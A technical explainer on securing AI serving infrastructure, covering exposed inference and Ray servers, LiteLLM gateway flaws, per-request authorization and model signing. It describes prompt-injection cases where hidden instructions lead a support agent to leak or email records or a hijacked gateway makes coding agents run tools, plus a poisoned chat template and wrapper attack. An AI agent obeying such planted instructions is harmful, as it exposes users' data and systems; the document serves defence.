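RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces through which programs use a model. It also recommends starting work early on physical limits to the bandwidth between systems that hold weights and the outside world. According to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report distinguishes 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels,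 ranging from protection against opportunistic criminals to protection against well-resourced states. Bandwidth limits address only some of the 38 attacks. For example, they don't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

Small secrets such as prompts and API keys can easily get past a bandwidth cap, since even 1 Mbit/s lets 10.8 GB leave in a day. A later RAND report makes a similar point about algorithmic insights, the ideas behind how a developer trains its models, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The example company gains little from a cap while it serves unmodified public weights, which anyone can download legally. A cap becomes more useful if the company trains the model further on private data.

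### Internal messages that run code

Large inference servers consist of several processes, sometimes on several machines, that constantly exchange messages. Many use the ZeroMQ messaging library for this. Its Python version has a convenience function, recv_pyobj, that passes whatever arrives to pickle, which can run code when it loads data.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how this pattern spread. The company's researchers found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on sockets (network connection points) that accepted messages from anyone. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied whole files between projects, and SGLang's vulnerable file opens with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The researchers also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some clearly belonging to production inference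 servers.

A default-deny rule on incoming traffic would have blocked outsiders and unrelated pods from connecting to those sockets. Binding each socket to an internal address, as Oligo Security recommends, would have removed the exposure to the internet but still let other pods in the cluster connect.

The vLLM flaw is harder to block. According to *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, it affected an older engine running one model across several machines. The secondary machines connect to the primary and unpickle what it sends. Because they open the connection themselves, an inbound rule on them doesn't help, and the company can't block the connection without breaking the model.

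An attacker on the local network could also redirect the traffic by making another machine answer at the primary's address. Mutual TLS would detect the impostor, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over the real primary and its certificate. NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM checks each message with a shared secret key, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls a machine that holds the key. Only replacing pickle with a data-only format removes the danger, as Meta did with JSON and Modular did with msgpack.

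Oligo Security counts the vLLM flaw as fixed because a newer, safe engine became the default. According to NVD, the maintainers chose not to repair the old engine and told anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network, so network restrictions are those users' only defense against the flaw.

SGLang has continued to have such problems. CERT/CC, the US coordination center for software flaws, reported in May that it had no patch to offer and no response from the maintainers (*SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability*, 2026). Attackers needed network access to the service, and SGLang had to be running in multimodal generation mode. For another pickle flaw, CERT/CC advised restricting network access until a patch arrived and noted that the maintainers had begun moving to msgpack.

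One of six further SGLang flaws was in a function that loads LoRA adapters, small add-ons that modify a model. CERT/CC found that an unauthenticated caller could use the function to run commands. The server's web interface exposes the function on the same port that receives prompts, so a network policy that lets the gateway send prompts also lets it call the function. The policy keeps other pods out, but stopping the gateway from calling the function requires checking the requests themselves.

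In November 2026 attackers used a code-execution flaw in SGLang against NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attackers gained control of one inference server and then reached other infrastructure, including an internal system from which they downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also accessed 18 agents on an older deployment, along with the agents' chat histories and logs. An inference server in the example stack is not allowed to open connections to such systems, so attackers could not spread this way unless they found another route or a usable credential. NEAR AI says the attackers could also have observed requests being processed on the captured server, which no network rule would have prevented.

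### Open Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, and AI teams use it for both training and serving. Its Jobs API runs any code submitted to it. In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed servers where this API did not require authentication, a campaign it named ShadowRay. No patched version was available at the time because Ray's maintainers dispute that the missing authentication is a vulnerability. They intend Ray for tightly controlled networks and tell users to provide the isolation themselves.

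The attacks returned on a larger scale. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some were decoys, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

The attackers first submitted a small job that made a server contact an address they controlled, to confirm that the server would run their code. Their next jobs downloaded scripts from GitLab. The scripts used Ray's scheduler to start copies of themselves on every machine in the cluster, opened reverse shells and mined cryptocurrency, using only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice. One compromised server had access to 240 GB of source code, models and datasets. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, 2025, and they moved to GitHub within days.

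Denying incoming connections to Ray's dashboard port would have stopped the attack at its first step. Denying outbound traffic would have broken most of the later steps, including the downloads, the shells, the mining and the search for new victims. But the miners used encrypted connections on port 443, the normal web port, so an outbound rule that allowed that port to any destination would have let them through. An allowlist that included GitHub, which many teams permit for ordinary development, would also have let them through.

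Neither rule would have stopped the spread inside a cluster once a job was running, because Ray's machines have to accept work from its scheduler. The rules also wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over a program that is allowed to submit jobs. If people need to reach the dashboard over the network, Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend putting a proxy in front of it to add authorization.

### Model servers on the public internet

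Ollama, a popular program for running models on local hardware, accepts connections only from the same computer by default. Changing one setting opens it to the network, and its local interface has no login. A stranger who finds it can then use the models, copy them or add new ones.

Counts of exposed servers vary widely because they measure different things. SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys saw 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack reports that a search of the scanning service Shodan found more than 25,000 in April 2026. The same search found 1,139 the previous September, though part of the rise probably came from better indexing.

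The most recent scan, by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026, covered 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%), according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Strangers had left marker entries in the model lists of 3,091 servers, and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare IP address. The scans' methods differ too much for the smaller total to show that exposure is falling. Censys found 63% more AI-related infrastructure on the internet over nine months, according to Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

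Ollama is only part of the problem. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a September count found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which just 2% had a web login. The security company Intruder checked the source code of the AI tools it found exposed to see why, and found that many don't turn authentication on by default (The Hacker News, *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, 2026).

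Attackers find such servers quickly. Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026) describes 14 decoys imitating LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama, which received their first malicious request within five hours. Only about 6% of the visiting addresses asked a model to generate anything, and roughly three quarters of all requests only checked what was available, for instance by listing models. This pattern would fit attackers who resell access. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that one criminal group scanned for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount.

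Denying incoming connections by default blocks all of this, but a Kubernetes policy protects only servers in a cluster. Many exposed Ollama hosts are on home or telecom networks, where the owner has to rely on Ollama's default setting or a firewall on the machine. The example company's policy also doesn't cover an employee's private test server.

### Objections in practice

Engineers who run large models object that the most sensitive traffic bypasses these rules. When a model spans several machines, the accelerators often exchange data through network hardware that writes directly into memory and avoids the operating system, where most Kubernetes plugins enforce their policies. Adding mutual TLS to all of these transfers could also slow the model considerably.

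Operators usually treat the machines that run one copy of a model as a single unit. Their fast network has no route to the internet, and the network hardware separates it from other groups of machines. This enlarges the implicit trust zone from one pod to the whole group, so one compromised machine may endanger the rest, much as in the vLLM case. The example model avoids the problem if its 140 GB fit on one machine's accelerators, as they do on many current servers.

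Another, more ordinary complaint is upkeep. Because the system fails closed, a new feature can fail if nobody wrote its rule, and programs lose their connections if SPIRE stays down long enough for their certificates to expire. These problems are smaller in a serving stack than in an office network because the stack has few kinds of connection and they seldom change. A company can record its normal traffic for a while, write the rules from that record and only then start blocking. Encryption adds little delay, since the programs exchange certificates once per connection and generating an answer often takes seconds.

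The best-supported objection is that many rules are never enforced. Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to enforce policies, and it accepts and stores a policy even when no installed component can apply it. Flannel, a common plugin, doesn't enforce them, and Google's managed Kubernetes requires customers to turn enforcement on or choose a newer network system, according to *Kubernetes Network Policies*, a practitioner's guide. The guide gives a first-hand account of teams spending days debugging policies on clusters that were never enforcing them.

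A company whose network policy silently allows everything sees no fault, because every legitimate connection works. Reading the configuration won't reveal the problem, so the company has to test connections that should be blocked. It should start a pod without the gateway's label, try to reach the inference server from it, and raise an alarm if the connection succeeds. It should also try to reach an outside address from an inference pod. The company should repeat both tests after every change to the cluster, since a new plugin can switch enforcement off and a single broad "allow" policy can reopen connections that the default had blocked.

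## Deciding each request to a model by policy

As the SGLang adapter flaw showed, network rules can't distinguish a customer's prompt from a command that the gateway shouldn't send. Per-request authorization checks each request separately against a policy. It works as a function with five inputs:

decision = f(identity, action, model, data, context)

The company's policy is to allow or deny each request based on the caller's identity, the action, the data and the context. The action is what the caller wants to do, such as send a prompt or change a setting. The data is the kind of information in the request, such as public text or personal records. The context covers other circumstances, such as the time of day or the network address the request came through. The company applies the policy to every call, so if it closes a customer's account, the customer's next request fails.

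*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a standard format for this exchange. The policy enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, context to the policy decision point, which answers true or false. In the example stack, the resource is the model, and the data's label can go in the context. The standard doesn't cover the language a company writes its policy in.

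Several familiar controls do part of this job. A login establishes who someone is at the start of a session, but not what that person may do an hour later. An API key identifies an account, and usually anyone holding the key can do whatever the account can. A rate limit caps the number of requests without checking whether the caller is allowed to make them. A content filter checks only the text, so it would pass a harmless question from someone with no right to use the model.

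Google's API keys show why a valid key should not be enough to call a model. Developers had put the keys in public web pages for services such as embedded maps, where they mainly identified a project for billing. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that when someone enabled Gemini in such a project, its existing keys could also call Gemini models, without any warning. Truffle Security found 2,863 of these keys on the public internet. By default, new keys also worked for every service enabled in the project. Google has since started blocking leaked keys from accessing Gemini. Under a deny-by-default policy, a map key could have called a model only if someone had written a rule allowing it.

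### One request, step by step

Suppose the company puts Envoy, an open-source proxy, in front of LiteLLM in the gateway pod and replaces its customers' API keys with access tokens, which are short-lived signed statements of who the caller is.

1. The customer's application gets an access token from the company's login service and sends it with a prompt.
2. Envoy checks the token's signature and expiry time and refuses the request if either check fails.
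3. Envoy holds the request and sends its details to a policy engine. Two common choices are Open Policy Agent, which is open source, and Cedar, which Amazon developed.
4. The policy engine compares the details with the company's rules and returns its decision.
5. Envoy forwards an allowed request to LiteLLM, which sends it on to the inference server. If the decision is deny, Envoy returns an error and LiteLLM never receives the request.
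6. Envoy logs the caller, the action, the model and the decision.

The third step needs care because callers usually name the model in the body of the request, next to the prompt. According to Envoy's *External Authorization*, the proxy can send the body to the policy engine, and one sample configuration sends at most the first 1,024 bytes. With that limit, the engine doesn't receive the model's name if a long prompt comes before it. The policy should then deny the request, or the company can have the gateway extract the name and send it separately.

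The request must also stay the same after the check. According to Envoy's documentation, a later processing step can send an approved request to a different destination with stricter requirements, bypassing that destination's check.

Each check adds some delay. Envoy waits up to 200 milliseconds for the policy engine by default and can record how long each check takes, so the company can measure the delay on its own traffic. Even 200 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer, but an agent that makes 100 calls in a row could take as much as 20 seconds longer. Running the policy engine in the same pod as Envoy avoids a trip across the network.

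Logs can leak credentials. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that when a customer's own filter returned the whole request, the proxy could copy API keys in plain text into its spending logs and monitoring data. Administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read the keys. The log should therefore identify the caller without including the credential.

### A short policy and four requests

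The example company could start with three rules and deny everything else:

1. A customer's application may send prompts to the open-weight model if its account is active.
2. Support staff may send prompts to an outside provider's model if the data is labeled public.
3. An administrator may change the gateway's settings if the request comes through the internal administrative address.

| Request | Evaluation | Decision |
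|---|---|---|
| A customer's application with an active account sends a prompt to the open-weight model | Rule 1 applies | Allow |
| A support employee sends records labeled personal to the outside provider's model | Rule 2 covers the caller, action and model, but the label is wrong | Deny |
| A customer's application calls the function that loads an adapter into the open-weight model | No rule covers this action | Deny |
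| A customer's application with an active account sends a prompt while the policy engine is down | Envoy receives no decision | Deny |

Rule 2 requires the label "public" instead of forbidding the label "personal", so data that nobody has labeled also stays inside the company. But if the support employee's own application sets the label, a false label, whether accidental or deliberate, defeats the rule. Labels are more reliable when they come from the system that stores the records.

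The network policy allows the adapter request, but this policy denies it. Its rules would do so even if the people who wrote them didn't know that the function existed.

In the last case, Envoy refuses a customer who is entitled to an answer because it can't reach the policy engine. Denying requests is the default in this situation, but an operator can change one setting to make Envoy fail open. That would keep customers served during an outage, but it would also let the support employee's and adapter requests through. An attacker who could crash the policy engine could then bypass the policy. It is safer to run several copies of the engine and accept an occasional refusal. If the company does fail open, Envoy counts the requests it lets through this way, and the company should raise an alarm when the count rises.

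### Agents that act for a user

The policy so far is written for callers that make requests on their own behalf, but an agent often makes them for someone else. Suppose the company runs a support agent that answers customers' questions using a model and a tool for looking up customer records.

If the agent uses its own credential, it needs access to every customer's records, because any customer might write in. A customer could then ask it for another customer's records, or an outsider could hide the same request in a document the agent will read. If the agent complies, the tool returns the records, since the agent is allowed to read them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them.

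The usual remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the user may perform it. The agent may read all customers' records but the customer may read only their own, so the agent can read only that customer's records during the conversation. In the format from Gazitt and colleagues, the company could name the customer as the subject and list the agent among the subject's properties. Both identities have to come from a token that the login service has signed, because a hidden instruction could otherwise make the agent name a different customer.

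LiteLLM offers a version of this for agents that several departments share. A finance agent, for example, can apply the permissions and budget of whoever started the request, and its records show who that was.

Checking both sets of rights doesn't stop a hidden instruction to do something the user is allowed to do. A customer is allowed to read their own records and send email, so an instruction to email those records to a stranger passes both checks. To prevent this, the company could leave outside email off the agent's list of actions or require the customer to confirm each message.

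Agents that run overnight have no user whose rights could limit them, so their own rights have to be narrow. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's experimental agent platform proposed code changes with a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner, and an attacker who extracted the token gained control of every repository.

### Every provider key in one place

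A gateway that checks every request usually also holds the company's keys to every outside provider, so an attacker who breaks into it can take them all. Prompts and answers also pass through it. LiteLLM, one such gateway, is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to data from the cloud security company Wiz cited in Shriki's *Off Guard* (2026). Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows that an attacker who controls the gateway can also add instructions to use tools to the answers it returns. Agents that rely on the gateway, such as the coding agent Claude Code, may then carry out those instructions.

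Resellers create demand for stolen keys. Unit 42 describes resellers known as transfer stations, many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces and sell access to leading models for a fraction of the normal price. Buying access at full price and reselling it at a discount would lose money, so many operators use stolen keys. Their software spreads customers' requests over a pool of keys and handles the billing. Operators can also read buyers' prompts or secretly substitute a weaker model.

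In some cases Unit 42 investigated, thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and the victims' charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Many providers set no default usage limit and bill at the end of a cycle, so a victim may not notice for weeks.

Without a gateway, each application and developer gets their own copy of the provider keys. The worms described earlier collect such keys from developers' machines. A gateway reduces the number of places a key can leak from and lets the company replace a stolen key in one step. Unit 42 recommends using one for this reason, though its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells such a product. Whether a gateway is worth using depends on how well it withstands attack.

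### The LiteLLM proxy's flaws in 2026

LiteLLM's record in 2026 gives the objection a good deal of support, since several of that year's flaws were in the code that controls who may do what.

The first, CVE-2026-42208, was in the API key check. The proxy inserted the caller's text directly into the database query that looked up the key, so an attacker without a valid key could send text that changed what the query did. This is called SQL injection. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. Paganini's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) reports attacks 36 hours after the flaw became public. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the security company Sysdig observed attackers reading database tables that held sensitive information.

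The second flaw made the proxy check access to one address but serve another. Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM, rebuilt the address of each request partly from the Host header, which the caller sets. According to LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+*, a crafted header could make the access check treat a protected management function as a public page, while the proxy still ran the function. The Starlette flaw is CVE-2026-48710, and OSV's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) records the resulting flaw in LiteLLM.

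The Host-header flaw also made other flaws worse. LiteLLM had a function for testing a connection to a new tool, and anyone with a valid key could use it to run commands on the proxy's machine. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai combined the two flaws to run commands without a key. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting the command flaw, though it was unclear whether they were also using the Host-header flaw.

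The third, CVE-2026-59822, is a case of failing open. LiteLLM accepts connections over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. Some callers present a token from another service, such as GitHub, which LiteLLM can't check. The proxy therefore treated any token that failed its check as belonging to another service and let the caller in with an empty identity, so even a meaningless token worked. Shriki reports that Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways and saw attackers use it against Wiz's decoys. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette to its list of exploited flaws in early September.

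An intruder's access through MCP depended on the customer's settings. LiteLLM has an option that opens a tool to every caller, and this included callers with an empty identity. An intruder could therefore query a database through any open tool that had access to one. A deny-by-default policy would have refused the request because it has no rule allowing callers without an identity.

Attackers did not always need a software flaw, because many operators left the gateway open. Wiz tested 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6% of them accepted the default master key or required no key at all. Shriki adds that a gateway with no authentication configured treated every visitor as an administrator, a behavior LiteLLM has since fixed. An administrator could submit a custom filter containing code that the server would run, so on these gateways a stranger could take over the machine. From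 there, the stranger could often steal credentials for the company's wider cloud environment.

*LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) describes two more flaws, which the security company Check Point found. One let any user, even with read-only access, change the gateway's core configuration and take it over. The other let attackers redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to their own server and collect the provider keys sent with them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*, Check Point advises companies to confirm that users with limited roles can't do more than their roles allow. The example company can do this by calling an administrative function with an ordinary customer's token and checking that it fails.

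LiteLLM has fixed all the numbered flaws above, but there were so many in one year that relying on the gateway's own access checks alone is still unwise.

### Limiting what a break-in yields

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. One Google Cloud user reported $82,314 in charges from a stolen key between February 11 and 12, 2026, compared with about $180 in a normal month, according to The Hacker News. Spread evenly over 48 hours, that is about $1,700 an hour, so a credential that expired after an hour would have limited the loss to roughly that amount.

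Expiry helps only if the thief can't renew the credential. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* examined login tokens that malware had stolen from people's browsers. Most of the tokens in one common format lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but they could often be renewed with longer-lived tokens, which malware can also steal. When the stolen data became public in August 2026, 1,843 tokens were still valid.

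Each credential should also allow as little as possible. A Unit 42 director told Business Standard that the damage depends on the permissions of the stolen account or credential. A provider key that works for only one model, has a daily spending limit and can't create more keys is worth much less to a reseller.

Separate administrative routes address another group of flaws. In the example stack, Envoy's public address would forward only prompts, and administrators would reach management functions through an internal address. Customers then couldn't call the configuration function that Check Point found open to every user. The separation should also stop the Host-header bypass, because Envoy would route each request by the path the caller actually requested. LiteLLM cautions that some proxies pass the header on unchanged and may not fully block the attack, so it treats a front proxy as a stopgap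 until the operator upgrades.

Separate routes wouldn't have stopped the SQL injection, since LiteLLM also checks keys on ordinary prompts. Envoy's signature check probably would have stopped it, because an injection string isn't a validly signed token. The network policy's outbound rules would have stopped a redirected request from carrying provider keys to an unlisted server.

A second check behind the gateway limits the damage if an attacker takes over the gateway. The proxy in each inference pod can verify both the customer's access token and the gateway's workload identity, then apply the policy again. *Envoy ext_authz*, a post by Cerbos, which sells policy software, proposes enforcing the same policy at both the gateway and the pod. The attacker could still reuse customers' tokens from requests passing through the gateway until the tokens expire, but couldn't invent a customer or load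 an adapter.

The two checks should run on different software. SecWest's *BadHost* notes that researchers discovered the Starlette flaw while auditing vLLM, which, like LiteLLM, uses Starlette. If the company relied on LiteLLM's check at the gateway and vLLM's check behind it, one attack might defeat both.

The second check protects only the company's own models. An outside provider that receives a valid key can't tell whether the gateway or a thief sent it. Unit 42 recommends network restrictions where a provider offers them, so that a key works only from the company's own addresses. A reseller with a copy then couldn't use it from elsewhere, but an attacker still inside the gateway could keep using the key from there.

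## What a signature on a model proves and what it does not

Access rules control who may send a prompt to a model, but not which model answers it. A signature lets the example company detect swapped weights, but a valid signature does not prove that the model is safe to serve.

### How the signing format works

A model is usually a directory of files. Besides the weights, it holds configuration files, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and often a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) puts one signature on the whole directory. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the format in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

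1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file in the directory.
2. It puts the file names and digests in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which travels with the model.

The signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, which according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* is an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer, the bundle, adds what someone else needs to verify the signature, such as a certificate or public key. Signing does not change the model's own files.

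To check a model, the company's tool verifies the signature on the manifest and compares the signer with the one the company expects. It then recomputes every file's digest. Suppose the example model had only three files (the digests here are invented and shortened):

| File | Purpose | Digest in the manifest | Digest in the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 8c1f… | 8c1f… |
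| config.json | Number and size of layers | 41d0… | 41d0… |
| chat_template.jinja | Layout of the conversation | b77e… | 03a9… |

Someone with access to the bucket has added a line to the template that tells the model to recommend a certain product. The attacker didn't change the manifest, so its signature is still valid, but the template's digest no longer matches the one in the manifest and the tool rejects the whole model. If the attacker wrote the new digest into the manifest, the signature would fail. The attacker could then sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, and the company would notice the problem only if its check specified the expected signer.

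### Long-lived keys and keyless signing

OMS works with several kinds of keys. In the traditional method, the developer keeps one private key for years and publishes the matching public key or certificate. This works offline, and the private key can stay inside a hardware device. But a thief who copies the key can sign models until the owner notices and persuades everyone to stop trusting the key.

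Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids keeping a key at all. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this keyless method as the default for models. In a training pipeline it works as follows:

1. The training job gets a signed token from an identity provider, a service that vouches for who a person or program is.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
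3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The tool stores the certificate and the proof with the signature.

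A company can check the model's signature years later, even after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

The proof that an entry belongs to the log is small even when the log is very large. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest represents every entry. The proof needs only one neighboring digest for each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so at 32 bytes per digest the proof is just under 1 kilobyte.

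The log also makes it public when an insider or a thief signs a model in the developer's name. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore advises signers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. This helps only if somebody watches, and it reveals misuse only after the model has been signed.

Keyless signing depends on the ten-minute limit, and a recent flaw could be used to bypass it. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on December 3, 2026, explains that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every possible message. An attacker with a single stolen identity token could get a certificate for that key. Sigstore lets signers prove when they signed with a timestamp on the signature. Because the signature never changed, the attacker could reuse one timestamp from within the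 ten minutes to keep signing new files indefinitely.

Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day for their Python library and for libraries in two other languages. The model-signing tool builds on the Python library, so companies that check models with the tool should confirm that they have the fixed version.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. The catalog marks each signed model with a badge. IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

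Google's Kaggle tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a design in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs each one using the uploader's account identity. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the signing format, but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment. There has been little public evidence in 2026 of other large hubs doing the same.

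Nobody seems to have published a recent count of signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found a low signing rate on Hugging Face, comparable to the 0.1% of npm packages and 0.5% of PyPI packages whose signed releases also appeared on GitHub. These figures predate OMS. They also count unusable signatures, including many on PyPI whose public keys were missing. The example company should expect many of the models it wants to lack a signature from their developer.

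### From a valid signature to a safe model

When a model does have a signature, the argument for serving it needs six premises:

1. The files are the ones that the signer signed.
2. The signature covers everything that affects the model's behavior.
3. The signer is the one the company expects.
4. This is the model, and the version, that the company meant to serve.
5. The signer's process was sound, so nobody tampered with the model before signing.
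6. Training left no hidden behavior in the weights.

The cryptography alone proves only that the files match the signature. Everything else depends on what the company configured its tool to accept and on how other people made the model. Even with all six in place, a model can give harmful answers that its developer knows about and hasn't managed to prevent.

### The files match the signature

To replace a file without changing its SHA-256 digest, an attacker would need to find another file with the same digest, which would take about 2^256 attempts by trial and error. Checking the digest therefore catches tampering on the way to the hub, at the hub, on the way to the company or in the company's own storage. Gan and Ghodsi include all four in their threat model.

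A matching signature doesn't show whether the model's files were good to begin with. Nesbitt (2026) makes the same point about software packages in *Signing is for the bad days*, where a recorded hash of the bytes can't show "whether they were ever the right bytes".

A developer's signature can also stop applying in ordinary use, when the company running the model changes the files itself. If its engineers compress the weights from 16 bits to 4 to save memory, the new files have new digests that the signature doesn't cover. The company therefore has to verify the original files before converting them, then sign the result with its own key. Its inference servers check that signature from then on, so the conversion job needs as much protection as the key.

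### Whether the signature covers everything

OMS can cover any file in the model's directory, but the people who sign and check the model decide which files to include. IBM's instructions, for example, skip Git's directory and settings file, which is reasonable because they aren't part of the model. Sigstore's *Releases* describes a riskier option that ignores any files in the model's directory that aren't listed in the manifest. With this option, an attacker could add a Python file without changing any signed digest, and that file might run if the inference server is set to run code from the model's directory.

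Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what can happen when the signature leaves out the files around the weights. They studied wrappers (scripts that build the prompt and format the answer) and the metadata files that hold the wrappers' settings. The attacker takes a genuine model, adds an altered wrapper and metadata file, and uploads the set again without changing the weights.

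The altered wrapper contains a marker, an innocent-looking piece of text. The metadata file holds two stored values, a and h. For every answer, the wrapper evaluates this condition:

allowed = [HMAC_k(marker) = a] and [SHA-256(N(wrapper)) = h]

HMAC is a digest that nobody can compute without a secret key, here called k. N removes comments and extra spaces, so tidying the wrapper's layout doesn't affect the result. If both values match, the wrapper changes the model's answer, for instance by adding a banner. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. The attack is called conjunctive because it needs both files. A scanner that reads the metadata finds only digests, and one that reads the wrapper finds no readable trigger.

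The study covered fifteen models and 75 combinations of model and test case, and the condition worked as designed every time. Without any defense, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of answers from the five models in the main test. When signatures covered the weights and packages but not the wrapper or metadata, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. Accuracy on most tasks changed by less than two percentage points, so ordinary quality tests would probably not have revealed the alteration.

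The drop under partial signing is hard to explain. Arif and colleagues attribute the variation to how programs display, parse and filter answers, but signing other files shouldn't affect any of those steps. The design of the attack is better evidence than the percentages, because a check that doesn't cover the wrapper can't detect a change to it.

The attack also requires a secret key that isn't in the uploaded files, so someone has to supply it when the program runs, for example through an environment variable. An attacker who could do that at the example company would already have some access to its systems. Without the key, an attacker could still write a wrapper that changes every answer, but it would be easier to spot. The changes in the study were harmless, and the subtler ones seldom worked. An attempt to reorder recommendations affected 17% of answers and one to reorder sources affected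 0.5%, largely because few answers contained a suitable list.

Unless the attacker is the signer, signing the wrapper and metadata along with the weights would stop the attack, because any alteration would change a signed digest. Arif and colleagues note that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the full set because they treat templates and settings as files that anyone may edit. They also propose a runtime check that compares the wrapper in use with a trusted digest and logs which version handled each answer. This check needs a source for the trusted digest, such as a signed manifest.

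The developer can't sign the files that the company adds. vLLM can load a chat template from a separate file, the gateway can add standing instructions to every prompt, and an adapter can change the model's behavior without changing the base weights. To cover all of this, the company has to sign its own release containing the weights, templates, adapters and settings.

### Whether the signer is the expected one

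A valid signature from an unknown signer gives no reason to trust a model, since anyone can create a key or open an account with an identity provider. IBM's verification command therefore specifies both the signer's email address and the identity provider that must vouch for it. The provider matters because a careless or malicious one could vouch for an address that belongs to someone else.

When a model is signed with a long-lived key, the company needs a trustworthy copy of the certificate to check the signature. NVIDIA tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from its NGC catalog. An attacker who controlled the catalog's servers could replace all three with a matching set, and the signature would still verify. The company can avoid this by saving the certificate once, confirming it through another channel, and using the saved copy for every later check.

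The expected signer may also be someone other than the developer. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a catalog page for Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. Users still have to trust that NVIDIA received the right files from Meta and didn't introduce a fault when preparing them. In the Kaggle design, the identity belongs to the uploader's account, so if someone other than the developer uploads a model, it has a valid signature from that person. The signature still prevents a model from a stranger's account from passing as one from Meta's.

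Account names are a weak basis for identity, however, as the takeovers of deleted Hugging Face accounts showed. If a hub vouches for a name that someone else can later register, the new owner could produce signatures that match the old owner's. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports a related problem at npm, which tied the identities it accepts for publishing to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID, and now expires unvalidated settings after 48 hours. A hub that signs models should use an account ID that it never reissues.

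### Rollback to an older model

Suppose the developer released version 1 of the example model, found that it could be made to reveal private training data, and fixed this in version 2. Both versions have valid signatures. An attacker who controls the bucket replaces version 2 with version 1 and its original signature file. Every digest matches and the signer is correct, so the company's check passes and its servers load the faulty version. This is called a rollback attack, and the attacker can carry it out without a signing key or any change to the signed files.

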